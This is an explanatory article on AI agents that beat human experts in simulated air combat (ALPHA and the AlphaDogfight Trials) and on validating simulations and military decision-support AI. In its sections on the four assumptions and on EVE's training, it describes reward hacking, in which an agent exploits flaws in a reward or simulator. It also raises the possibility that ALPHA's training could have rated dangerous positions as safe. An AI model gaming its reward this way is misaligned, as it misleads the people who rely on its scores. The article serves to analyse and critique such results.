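# AI agents that beat human experts in simulated air combat, and the validation of AI for military decision support

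## What simulated air combat, decision support and validation mean

Simulated air combat is fighting between aircraft that exist only inside a computer. A program calculates, many times a second, where each aircraft is, what its sensors detect and whether a shot hits, while people, software or both do the flying. Air forces use such programs to train pilots, plan missions and develop tactics, and to test equipment under conditions too dangerous or expensive to stage with real aircraft. Over the past decade, researchers have also used them to set human pilots against agents, which are software that observes a situation and chooses actions, here usually by flying an aircraft. The agents have often won. ALPHA beat a retired US Air Force colonel in trials in 2015–2016, and another agent won all five fights against an F-16 pilot in 2020.

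Military staffs are also adopting AI that advises people by drafting plans, proposing targets or answering questions. Much of the evidence about both this AI and air combat agents comes from artificial settings. Validation means judging how far that evidence applies to war.

### How an air combat simulation is put together

The US Department of Defense instruction *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), which sets American policy, defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, and a simulation as a method for running a model over time. An air combat simulation combines several models. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023) describes a deliberately simple simulation that the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment built for training agents.

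The simulator's flight dynamics model determines how an aircraft moves. The piloting software sets a target height, speed and course, and an autopilot converts these into an acceleration and a rate of rotation, which are used to calculate the aircraft's next position and velocity. Agents need enormous numbers of practice runs, so the developers wanted the simulation to run much faster than real time. They left out gravity and air pressure and approximated the aircraft's physical limits by capping acceleration and rotation. Without gravity, climbing doesn't slow the aircraft and diving doesn't speed it up, although pilots in a real dogfight constantly trade height for speed. Leaving out gravity does little harm to an agent learning to keep formation at a fixed height, the researchers' demonstration task, but it would matter much more to one learning to dogfight.

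Sensor models calculate what each aircraft's crew could know. The Norwegian simulator keeps the true state of every aircraft separate from each aircraft's own estimate, which it builds from navigation equipment, sensors and datalink messages from friendly aircraft. The designer can give an agent either version. An agent that receives the true state always has the enemy aircraft's exact position, even when a real pilot would have lost sight of that aircraft.

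Weapon models range from a full calculation of a missile's flight to a geometric rule. A common shortcut uses the weapon engagement zone, the region around an aircraft in which its weapon can hit a target. An opponent who enters the zone loses the fight, or loses points for each moment spent there.

The opponent may be a person at a second set of controls, another agent or a script. To write a script, programmers traditionally interview experienced pilots and turn their answers into rules. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, call this laborious and warn that knowledge can be lost between the interview and the code. Pilots in training find the resulting opponents predictable, and instructors have to control these opponents partly by hand to produce a useful fight.

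A simulation also needs a scoring rule and a rule for when to stop. In a contest the score settles who won. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which software learns the actions that earn the most reward, the score also shapes how the agent flies. The agent searches for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

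Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is usually a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an agent acts ten times a second and γ is 0.99, a hit one minute from now is worth about a quarter of one per cent of a hit now. The choice of γ can therefore push an agent towards snap shots and away from patient positioning. Designers also choose the rewards. To teach a wingman to hold formation, Strand and colleagues gave it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, which fell along a bell-shaped curve with distance from the assigned spot. On the standard formula for such a curve, their setting gives roughly 0.6 at one kilometre and 0.14 at two.

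### Within and beyond visual range

In combat within visual range, or dogfighting, the pilots can see each other and fight with guns and short-range missiles. Much depends on who can turn, climb or slow down to aim a weapon first. A simulation can capture a fair part of such a fight with a good flight dynamics model and simple geometry.

Beyond visual range, crews fight with radar and longer-range missiles, often across tens of kilometres. They may not know how many aircraft they face or whether a radar contact is hostile. Either side may jam the other's radar, and a missile can take so long to arrive that its target has time to turn and outrun it. Simulating this kind of combat depends less on modelling aerodynamics and more on modelling sensors, electronic warfare and deception, where the facts about a foreign air force are mostly secret. Gorton and colleagues recommend that researchers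 emphasize these longer-range scenarios more. Skill at one range is weak evidence of skill at the other, since an agent that excels at close-range turning fights may be unable to handle an uncertain radar contact.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Suppose a driving school buys a simulator. Engineers first verify it by checking that the program does what its designers specified, such as calculating stopping distance from the formula in the design. They then validate it by braking a real car on dry and wet roads and comparing its stopping distances with the simulated ones. A correctly coded formula may still be wrong for ice. Finally, the licensing authority decides that learners may count hours in the simulator towards training in spotting hazards. This official decision is called accreditation, and it does not cover teaching skid recovery on the same simulator.

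The Department of Defense defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". The statement of that use must cover the class of problem, how people will run the simulation and the kind of output they will take from it. The department's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) stresses that accrediting a model does not approve it for every use. A simulation accredited for one application must be accredited again before it can support an operational test in another.

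A simulation's validity can depend on the conditions as well as the purpose. Under the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a simulation may count as valid under some conditions but not others. The document bars testers from validating a simulation on the data used to create, fit or train it. A lack of live data for part of the range of conditions may rule out accreditation for that part.

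Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces a stated part of reality, such as aerodynamics, sensors or enemy behaviour. A simulator can have high fidelity in its aerodynamics and low fidelity in its enemy radars, so the term "high-fidelity simulator" means little unless it specifies which parts are accurate. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the real world. A similar gap can exist between two simulators, because an agent may fail in any environment that differs slightly from the one it trained in.

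Validation also requires testers to choose what to compare. In its simulation guidebook, the Department of Defense prefers specific quantities that strongly affect mission success, such as the range at which an enemy detects an aircraft. It advises against comparing overall mission success or the balance of surviving forces, because these carry large uncertainties and live tests can rarely estimate them directly. Testers can measure a detection range on many flights, but they cannot stage enough real air battles to learn a true win rate. Even if every component is valid, the simulation as a whole may not be. In its guidance, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, considers validating every component ideal but puts more weight on whether the components and the environment together represent the real system adequately for the intended use.

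### The simulator, the agent and the person

Validation can apply to the simulator, the agent, or the person working with the software. Validating one does not validate the others.

Developers might train a cockpit aid in a simulator to tell a pilot when to turn away from an approaching missile. If engineers fire real missiles at drones and find that the simulated missiles fly equally far, within an agreed margin, they have validated the simulator for missile range. But the aid may have been trained only against single missiles and give its cue too late when two arrive together. Even if further training fixes this and the cue is right 95 times in 100, the squadron could do worse than before. Pilots might stop watching their own displays and follow the five wrong cues, or distrust the aid and hesitate over the good ones.

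Automation bias usually means the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for consistently overestimating or underestimating how dependable an automated system is. Both of the squadron's failures fit that broader definition, and testing the aid alone would not reveal either of them.

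Test organisations already separate some of these questions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes two phases of testing in the US Air Force. Developmental testing takes place during engineering and checks whether a system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing measures whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the system under conditions as close as possible to combat. Users are therefore fully involved only in the second phase. The committee found that keeping the two phases separate had worked well for most Air Force weapons for some 70 years but fails for AI, because developers have to keep retraining and retesting it as conditions change.

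The agent is also hard to validate because a tiny change in input can sharply change the output of learned software, so good average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. When the Department of Defense issued its AI testing guidebook in February 2025, the armed services had published no procedures or standards for validating machine-learning models.

### From a simulated win to a real one

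A report that an agent beat an experienced pilot in a simulator describes something that happened. Predicting from it that the agent would beat such a pilot in combat requires four assumptions.

The simulator's physics has to be realistic, at least for the manoeuvres that decided the fight. If an agent wins by turning harder than a real airframe could withstand, its win is due to the simulator's unrealistic physics. A human pilot on the ground also avoids the crushing load of a hard turn, but loses the bodily cues he has spent years learning to use.

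The simulated sensor data have to resemble what real equipment would deliver, including delays, errors and gaps. The Department of Defense warns in its AI testing guidebook that features of the real environment missing from a simulation are particularly dangerous for learned models, which may depend on details of the data that a person would think irrelevant. Inaccurate timing of sensor inputs can also distort the results.

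A third assumption is that the simulated opponent behaves like a real enemy. Beating one pilot or one script shows only that an agent can beat that opponent's habits. A human opponent in a simulator also knows he will survive a mistake, so he may fly more boldly or more carelessly. Foreign forces are even harder to represent. American policy gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether a simulation represents them properly, but if the agency lacks information about a weapon, running the simulation more times will not supply it. Real enemies also change their tactics after they meet a new system.

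Finally, the rules and scoring have to reward what matters in war. A contest's rules set the number of aircraft, their starting positions, their weapons and what counts as a win. If the scoring treats shooting down an enemy and dying as a good result, an agent will learn to charge head-on. Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits a flaw in the reward or the simulation and scores highly in training through behaviour that would not work in operations. Combat also requires things that a duel may leave out, such as identifying the target, protecting others and having enough fuel to get home.

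None of the four assumptions has to hold perfectly. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its simulation guidebook that a simulation can only approximate the real system, however much money is spent on it. An error matters only if the result depends on it, and testers can probe this by changing a doubtful input, such as the delay in the radar picture, and seeing whether the agent still wins. A failed assumption leaves open whether the agent would win a real fight.

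Simulator errors are a greater concern for AI agents than for human pilots. A pilot with years of experience in real aircraft brings habits learned there, but an agent trained only in a simulator searches for whatever earns reward in that program, which can include exploiting its faults. A simulator that is accurate on average may still be badly misleading about how such an agent would perform in a real aircraft, because the agent may fly mostly in the conditions that the simulator models incorrectly.

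### Why advice is harder to score than a dogfight

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. It may rank threats, propose a target or lay out several courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out a mission. The person may accept, change or reject the recommendation.

A dogfight ends in a countable result, but a recommendation often has no single right answer to compare it with, since several plans may be reasonable and a sound one can fail through bad luck. If the commander rejects the recommendation, nobody sees what it would have led to. If he accepts it, the outcome also depends on how well his forces carry it out and on what the enemy does. Early errors can also be hard to trace. The National Academies give the example of software that mislabels an object because nothing like it appeared in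 training, and the label is then used in a targeting decision.

How much decision-support software helps or harms depends on how the user handles its recommendations. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 70 sound and 30 unsound, to officers who would make 80 sound decisions in those cases on their own. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 70 sound decisions, 10 fewer than without the software. Another officer rejects 20 of the unsound recommendations but also 10 of the sound ones, so she accepts 60 sound recommendations. If she decides the 30 rejected cases herself at her usual rate, she makes 24 more sound decisions. Her total is 84, four more than without the software.

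Calculating the benefit also required the officers' record without the system, which was 80. Such a figure is seldom available in war, because no staff fights the same battle twice. In an exercise, testers can give the same problem to staffs with and without the software and compare the results, but they then have to show that the exercise resembles war in the respects that matter.

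## ALPHA: a fuzzy-logic agent against a retired Air Force colonel, 2015–2016

ALPHA is software that flies a group of simulated fighter aircraft. Psibernetix, a three-man company in Ohio, began developing it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015, mainly to give pilots a better computer-controlled enemy to train against. That October, Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel, flew against it. ALPHA shot him down every time, and he never shot down any of its aircraft.

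*Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account. Nicholas Ernest ran Psibernetix, and Kelly Cohen had guided his doctoral work at the University of Cincinnati. Lee himself was one of the paper's six authors. ALPHA follows if-then rules written in ordinary words. Under one rule, an aircraft fires if its launch computer's confidence is moderate and its shots in the mission have been very accurate.

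### Rules that can be partly true

An ordinary if-then rule needs a sharp limit. If software must evade any enemy within 30 miles, it reacts fully to an aircraft at 29.9 miles and ignores one at 30.1. Fuzzy logic makes the change gradual by letting a statement be partly true. A membership function converts a measurement, such as distance, into a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well a label such as "close" applies. Gorton and colleagues explain that when a rule joins two conditions with "and", the software takes the smaller of the two numbers.

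A simple system might score, from 0 to 100, how defensive a pilot should be towards one enemy. The numbers here are illustrative, not ALPHA's. "Close" has a truth value of 1 out to 10 nautical miles and falls linearly to 0 at 40 miles. "Far" is 1 minus the value of "close". "Pointing at us" is 1 when the enemy's nose points straight at our aircraft and falls to 0 at 90 degrees off, and "pointing away" is 1 minus that value.

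An enemy is 22 miles away with his nose 27 degrees off. He is close to the degree (40 − 22)/30 = 0.6, and far to the degree 0.4. He is pointing at us to the degree 1 − 27/90 = 0.7, and away to the degree 0.3. Four rules cover every combination:

| If the enemy is | and is pointing | then the score is | Strength of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| close (0.6) | at us (0.7) | 90 | 0.6 |
| close (0.6) | away (0.3) | 50 | 0.3 |
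| far (0.4) | at us (0.7) | 40 | 0.4 |
| far (0.4) | away (0.3) | 10 | 0.3 |

The software still has to combine the rules. One common way is to average their scores, weighted by strength:

(0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 10) / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 88/1.6 = 55

If the aircraft evades at any score above 50, it evades here. At 28 miles, the same enemy would score about 49 and the aircraft would carry on. The score changes gradually with distance, but the threshold still makes the final decision switch abruptly. A designer can also trace the score to its rules, since the first rule supplied 54 of the 88 points in the numerator.

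### Linking small rule systems into a tree

Fuzzy-logic aids for air combat existed before ALPHA. *Adaptation of Mamdani Fuzzy Inference System Using Neuro-Genetic Approach* describes one for pilots and mission commanders that an Australian defence research organisation helped develop. It weighed four factors. If each factor has three labels, a system of that size needs 3⁴ = 81 rules to cover every combination. ALPHA takes in more than 150 inputs, so even with only two labels each, a single set of rules would need 2¹⁵⁰ rules, or about 10⁴⁵.

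A genetic fuzzy tree avoids this by splitting a large decision into small ones, each with its own rule system that passes its result to the next. In ALPHA's defensiveness branch, the first system takes the horizontal distance to an enemy and the altitudes of both aircraft, and calculates the enemy's effective range. The second combines that range with the enemy's bearing and rate of turn to produce a score between 0 and 100 per cent. If each input had three labels, a single system covering all five measurements would need 243 rules, while the two linked systems would need 27 each, or 54 in total.

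The saving discards some information, because the second system receives the effective range but not the altitudes used to calculate it. If the right response to a turning enemy were different at high altitude, this branch could not learn the difference. Ernest and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that good design can reduce or even remove it.

Other branches handle high-level tactics, firing, evasion and situational awareness. The developers can also write known solutions or air force doctrine directly into the tree, so not all of ALPHA's skill came from training. Lee contributed tactical advice this way.

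### Training with EVE

A fuzzy system still needs settings that define where "close" ends and what each rule outputs. A genetic algorithm searches for good settings by imitating natural selection. It creates many versions of a controller, tests them, and combines the best into a new generation. *Learning of Intelligent Controllers for Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2014) describes an early use of a genetic algorithm to tune several linked fuzzy systems at once, in a program called LETHA that guided unmanned aircraft on simulated strike missions.

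For ALPHA, Psibernetix replaced the standard genetic algorithm with its own learning system, EVE, a genetic fuzzy tree built to train other trees. Each candidate ALPHA flew in its own copy of the simulator, and EVE used the results to produce the next generation. EVE adjusted all the rule systems together, because changing one alters the inputs to the next. The paper does not disclose how EVE creates a new generation.

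Some evidence suggests that EVE worked better than the algorithm it replaced, but it comes from tests of LETHA in a much simpler simulator. *Fuzzy Logic Based Intelligent Agents for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2015) compares the two algorithms on 12 missions that LETHA had not trained on. After training with an optimised genetic algorithm, LETHA destroyed every enemy unit without a loss in 91 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the mission. After training with EVE, it did so in 98 to 100 per cent. Training with EVE was also more than ten times faster, taking under two hours on a laptop. However, the company's founder was reporting on his own product, and the paper does not give the number of attempts per mission.

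ALPHA trained first against the program that the laboratory already used to fly enemy aircraft, and then against fixed versions of itself. EVE scored kills, misses and deaths, and also continuously subtracted points for how defensive each ALPHA aircraft was, so that a safe victory would score higher than a narrow escape. This penalty favoured quick missions in which the enemy rarely came close to a shot. If EVE could alter the rules that calculated defensiveness, it could have raised the score by rating dangerous positions as safe, a form of reward hacking. The paper does not explain whether the developers ruled this out.

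### Two blue fighters against four red ones

The fights took place in AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, which Boeing had delivered to the laboratory in 2013. AFSIM supplied ALPHA with sensor data that included noise and possible failures. The simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons did not represent specific real types. The paper's abstract calls the environment "extreme-fidelity", but Ernest said in a university press release that it still needed more realistic aerodynamic and sensor models.

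All the combat was beyond visual range. In the mission that Ernest and colleagues describe, ALPHA flew four red fighters that started over a defended coast, and two blue fighters started 54 nautical miles to the west. All six fighters had the same mechanical performance. Each blue fighter carried four long-range and four short-range missiles, while each red one carried four medium-range missiles. Blue also had an airborne warning and control aircraft, whose radar covered every direction. The red fighters had only their own radars, and ALPHA did not know in advance how many enemies it faced.

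The developers describe red as having the smaller missile load, which is true of each aircraft. But red had twice as many aircraft, so both sides carried 16 missiles. Blue could shoot first, but eight of its missiles were short-range weapons of little use in a long-range fight, which left it with eight useful missiles against red's 16.

ALPHA's pincer tactic took advantage of these numbers. Two red fighters climbed and approached from wide angles on opposite sides while the other two slowed down and stayed back. One of the flanking fighters fired a missile that was unlikely to hit but came close enough to force the blue aircraft to turn towards the other flank. The second flanking fighter then fired two missiles into their path. Its launch computer reported that the targets could easily escape, but it did not account for the first missile, which had cut off their best escape route. If the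 blues survived or fired back, the two fighters behind could join the attack with height and speed to spare.

Firing the first shot too early would have let the blues escape another way, and firing it too late would have brought the red fighter too deep into the range of blue's missiles. In a second example, the blues fired first and forced the reds to evade, but used up many of their long-range missiles. One blue fighter then overextended itself in an attack, and the reds surrounded and destroyed both blues. Both examples appear to show ALPHA fighting other software, since the paper describes them before moving on from "AI-flown enemies" to human opponents.

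On one core of an ordinary 3.2 GHz processor, ALPHA read the sensor data, assessed the situation and revised its plans for all four aircraft 154 times a second. Ernest and colleagues put a person's visual reaction time at 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, which is long enough for 23 to 46 of ALPHA's cycles. At long range, a quarter of a second rarely decides whether a missile's target escapes, because a missile averaging a kilometre a second takes 50 seconds to cover 50 kilometres. ALPHA probably benefited more from being able to track every aircraft and missile at once and coordinate four fighters without radio calls.

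### Lee's defeats

Lee was a former air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from a ground radar station or a radar aircraft. He had graduated from the Air Force's weapons school, taught the tactics of enemy air forces, and taken part in thousands of intercepts, some from fighter cockpits. Headlines called him a fighter pilot, a description that does not appear in the paper. His experience was still relevant because planning a long-range missile fight is close to a battle manager's daily work.

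He first watched an early ALPHA fly the red side against another version of ALPHA flying blue. Red was competitive, but both sides often lost heavily. Lee and Psibernetix then developed tactics that better exploited red's numbers and blue's mistakes. The revised ALPHA destroyed the blue force with few or no losses.

When Lee took over the blue aircraft himself, he easily beat the laboratory's older program but lost every time to the mature ALPHA, after long engagements. The paper does not state how many times he tried, how long he practised or how many red aircraft survived. It describes its findings as preliminary and says formal results will follow in later publications.

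Without the number of fights, it is hard to judge how much Lee's losses show. If he fought only three times, a pilot with a 63 per cent chance of winning each fight would still lose all three about one time in twenty. If he fought ten times, a pilot with a 26 per cent chance of winning each fight would lose all ten about as often. Either way, the fights tested only one person.

Lee's role in the project also makes the result harder to interpret. He had helped design the tactics ALPHA used to beat him, so he may have known its weaknesses better than an outsider, which would make his defeats more impressive. But those tactics may also have suited his way of fighting. He also co-wrote the paper and had an interest in the project's success, so his description of ALPHA as the most "aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen is not independent.

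Lee's controls were limited too. Psibernetix had built a simple interface so that people could fly against ALPHA in-house, and Ernest and colleagues describe the control it gave over two blue aircraft as modest but reasonable. Lee presumably used this interface or something similar, since the paper describes no other. A real pair of fighters has at least two pilots, each with a full cockpit. One person directing two aircraft against four has to divide his attention in a way that ALPHA does not.

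However, neither the controls nor the numbers can fully explain his defeats, because he had easily beaten the older program when it flew the red side. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper, and it supports the modest conclusion that ALPHA was a much harder training opponent than the software it replaced. Testing whether ALPHA was better than people would have required comparing its results with those of experienced pilots flying the four red aircraft on the same mission, and the paper reports no such test.

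ALPHA may also have received information that a real fighter would lack. Lee told the university that ALPHA seemed to react instantly when he fired a missile. One of ALPHA's inputs was the number of shots enemy aircraft had taken, and the paper does not explain which sensor would have detected them. A real crew may learn late, or not at all, of a missile fired from tens of miles away. If the simulator reported launches too reliably, that accounts for some of ALPHA's skill at evasion.

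### Later trials and press claims

The university's press release, *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016), went further than the paper, reporting that ALPHA had since beaten other experts, even with deliberate limits on its aircraft's speed, turning, missiles and sensors. It also gave ALPHA's decision time for four fighters as less than a millisecond. The paper gives a similar figure, more than 1,100 cycles a second, but this excludes the time spent receiving and interpreting data. The full cycle took about seven times as long.

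Other outlets exaggerated further. IBTimes UK's *Fighter pilot AI proves unbeatable in aerial combat* reported that the handicapped version had beaten Lee himself, although according to the press release those wins came against other experts. The University of Cincinnati's *UC engineers create AI that can beat pilots in dogfights* (2020) described the victory as a dogfight, but none of these fights was one. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Drone Defeats Fighter Pilot* (2016) correctly reported that the missile battles were beyond visual range. In the press release, Cohen compared ALPHA to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. But Kasparov played under the ordinary rules of chess and anyone can replay the games, while no score has been published for Lee's fights.

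Ernest was more careful. He told WVXU, a local radio station, that ALPHA was "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem". *AFRL-Funded AI Beats Fighter Pilots in Simulated Dogfights*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported on a larger round of tests that he described at a London conference that November. Twelve fighter pilots had flown with and against ALPHA. The testers limited ALPHA's aircraft to turns of 1.9 g, well below what a fighter can manage, and made them 200 knots slower than the humans' aircraft. The humans again had longer-range missiles and airborne radar support. ALPHA still won many fights, some with four aircraft against two and some with two against two.

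These tests answer some of the objections to Lee's fights. They involved more people, all fighter pilots, and ALPHA won at least some fights without outnumbering its opponents. But Ernest told the conference, "This is not reality." The article also doesn't separate the results by force size or give the number of fights, so "numerous wins" could mean most of them or only a minority.

Psibernetix does not appear to have published the formal results it promised. In June 2019 the French defence and electronics company Thales announced that it had bought Psibernetix for an undisclosed price (Aviation Today, 2019). Thales claimed that ALPHA had "consistently defeated the world's top pilots", which goes well beyond anything in the paper. None of these accounts describes ALPHA flying a real aircraft. Thales mainly wanted AI that regulators could certify for safety-critical uses, and Psibernetix's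 method was supposed to make this possible by allowing mathematical proof of how the software behaves.

### What a proof about the rules covers

Ernest had made the same argument for ALPHA from the start. "We can produce mathematical proofs that the AI won't do anything bad," he told Breaking Defense. The claim has a sound basis because a fuzzy tree has a finite list of readable rules, and its calculations are simple enough to translate into logical formulas. Ernest and colleagues propose using a model checker, a program that tests whether such formulas always satisfy a stated requirement. Their proposed checker uses a satisfiability modulo theories solver to search for input values that would break the requirement. If the solver proves that none exist, the requirement holds for every input in the permitted range, including combinations no tester would think to try.

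Suppose the designers of the illustrative system above require a score of at least 80 whenever an enemy is within 10 miles and his nose is no more than 20 degrees off. Within 10 miles, "close" is fully true and "far" is fully false, so only the first two rules count. The score is then 90 − 40 × (angle/90), which is about 81 at 20 degrees and higher at any smaller angle, so the requirement always holds. If the designers extended it to 30 degrees, the solver would find a counterexample, such as 30 degrees itself, where the score is about 77. The designers could then change the rules or the requirement.

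*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), on software that predicts how long a jet engine will last, lists other requirements that suit this method. A solver could check that an output always stays within its limits, that it moves in only one direction as a given input rises, and that the rules cover every possible case. The paper states that nobody ran a solver, so these properties remain unproven. Similarly, ALPHA's developers reported that they could translate its rule systems into a form suitable for checking, but the 2016 paper does not name any requirement that ALPHA passed.

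ALPHA would also be harder to check than the engine software, which has 13 inputs and no memory of past inputs. ALPHA has more than ten times as many inputs and uses the history of some of them. It changes its behaviour during a mission, for example by adjusting the range at which it fires if the enemy keeps evading its missiles. A proof about its rules at take-off would not automatically cover the adjusted version.

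Researchers have since completed proofs for simpler tasks. *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation* (Arnett, Ernest and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a drone that had to capture a target while staying inside a safety corridor with fixed virtual walls. This requirement is easy to write down because the designers decide where the walls are.

Combat has no comparable definition of "won't do anything bad." Designers could require that ALPHA never fire at an aircraft marked as friendly, and a solver might prove that it never will. But if the identification system marks a friendly aircraft as hostile, ALPHA can shoot it down without breaking the rule. The proof covers how the software responds to its inputs, but only tests of the sensors can show whether those inputs are correct.

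Proof helps even less in judging tactics. A solver can consider every value of the enemy's distance and speed, but a proof that ALPHA wins would also need a description of how the enemy fights, and would hold only for enemies who fit it. Ernest and colleagues warn that opponents will try to fool the system, perhaps with strange or even suicidal moves. In the pincer, the first red fighter has to shoot before it comes too far within range of blue's missiles. If a real enemy's missile flew ten miles farther than ALPHA assumed, that fighter could follow every verified rule and still be shot down before it fired.

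## The AlphaDogfight Trials: learned agents against an F-16 pilot, 2020

No score was published for ALPHA's fights against Lee, but the next well-known contest was streamed publicly. On 20 August 2020, software from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won all five simulated gun duels against an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, organised the event as the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. The runner-up's developers, from the arms company Lockheed Martin, later published the rules and their training method, which show where much of the agents' advantage came from.

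### Eight teams and three trials

At the launch, DARPA (2019) described the trials as a way to attract AI developers to a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which would automate air-to-air combat and build pilots' trust in AI. DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from major defence contractors to a four-person firm. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contest.

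*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice opponents that APL also supplied. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level. Scripted opponents recognised the state of the fight and chose a set response, such as slowing sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, to make it overshoot. The strongest, AlphaMav0, had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

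At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' agents struggled simply to fly, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that by the second, in January 2020, pilots thought the agents' flying looked a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres. The pandemic delayed the third and final trial and forced it online, and the teams used the time for a practice tournament in May. The final lasted three days. The agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four went into a knockout on the third, with 20 bouts in each match.

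| Match on the last day | Score |
|---|---|
| Heron Systems v. Aurora Flight Sciences (semi-final) | 17–2 |
| Lockheed Martin v. PhysicsAI (semi-final) | 13–2 |
| Heron Systems v. Lockheed Martin (final) | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems v. "Banger" | 5–0 |

For security reasons, DARPA identified Heron's human opponent only by his call sign, Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the instructor course at the Air Force's weapons school. Each bout began at a different altitude, with neither side in a better position. In the first four, Heron's agent, Falco, shot him down quickly as the two aircraft met. In the fifth, Banger turned hard to gain separation and took the fight down towards the minimum altitude, where he lasted longer but still lost. The match took about ten minutes. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that Banger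 did not fire a shot in any bout.

### A gun without bullets

The Lockheed team's paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2023), describes the simulator as high-fidelity, which is a fair description of its aerodynamics. The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source flight model, to calculate how an F-16 would respond to its controls. An agent could adjust the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle fifty times per simulated second. It received detailed data about its own aircraft, including speed, fuel and thrust. It also received the opponent's exact position, velocity, attitude, rate of rotation and remaining health, with no sensor noise.

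The gun was much less realistic, since nobody fired anything. An aircraft took damage whenever it was 500 to 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a cone 2° wide extending from the opponent's nose. The attacker therefore had to point within 1° of the target, which at 1,000 feet means within about 17 feet. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d)/2500

At 1,000 feet the damage rate is 2000/2500, or 0.8 per second. Pope and colleagues don't give the starting health, but if it was 1, as the formula suggests, an agent that held its aim at that distance would destroy its target in 1.25 seconds, or about 63 decisions. At 2,500 feet the rate falls to 0.2 per second, and destroying the target would take five seconds.

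An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost at once. If both were still flying after 300 seconds, the bout was a draw.

This scoring removed much of the skill of gunnery. A shell that averages 3,000 feet a second takes a third of a second to cover 1,000 feet, so a real pilot has to aim ahead of a target crossing in front of him, but in the contest he had to point straight at it. Ammunition was also unlimited. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that the cone also meant the teams didn't have to teach an agent when to fire.

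### How Lockheed's agent learned

An untrained agent almost never points within a degree of another fighter, so it could fly many bouts without scoring and learn nothing. Pope and colleagues therefore used reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards for steps towards the goal. Depending on what they were teaching, they rewarded the agent for pointing at its opponent, getting behind it and closing the distance, and penalised the agent when the opponent gained the same advantages.

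One penalty kept the agent away from the 1,000-foot minimum altitude. It was close to zero at 1,400 feet, reached 2 at 1,300 feet and was almost at its maximum of 4 by 1,200 feet. An agent that avoided this penalty would pull up well above the minimum.

The team trained its networks with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm with two parts. The actor sets the controls, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation. The algorithm adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the reward received plus the estimated value of the next situation. It then adjusts the actor to favour actions with higher estimates from the critic.

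The word "soft" refers to a bonus for variety. Leaving out the discount factor, the actor maximises the expected sum over all steps of

rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ))

rₜ is again the reward, and π(·|sₜ) is the set of probabilities the actor gives to the possible actions in situation sₜ. H is the entropy of those probabilities, which grows as the actor spreads its choices more evenly, and α sets the weight of this entropy bonus. If a left turn and a right turn look equally good, the bonus keeps the agent trying both, so it is less likely to settle early on a poor habit.

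Lockheed trained three specialists this way. Control Zone learned to stay behind the opponent, in the region where it cannot shake off a pursuer. The other two, Aggressive Shooter and Conservative Shooter, received no reward for being behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. Aggressive Shooter received more reward for close shots, which do the most damage but leave it more open to a counterattack. Conservative Shooter received the same reward for shots at any range and learned to hold a firing position even when the damage was small.

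After training the specialists for up to a month, the team froze them and trained a fourth network, the policy selector, to choose ten times a second which specialist should fly. All the networks used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so the selector, which made fewer decisions per second, gave more weight to later rewards. For the selector, a hit five seconds away counted for about 61 per cent of an immediate one, compared with about 8 per cent for a specialist making 50 decisions a second.

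The agent first fought easy scripted aircraft. Once it was winning more than half its bouts, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the agent and imitations of rival teams' software, until the pool reached 30. The training program then chose difficult opponents more often, but kept each opponent's share between 0.2 and 11.7 per cent so that the agent would not lose its skill against earlier opponents or train too narrowly against one.

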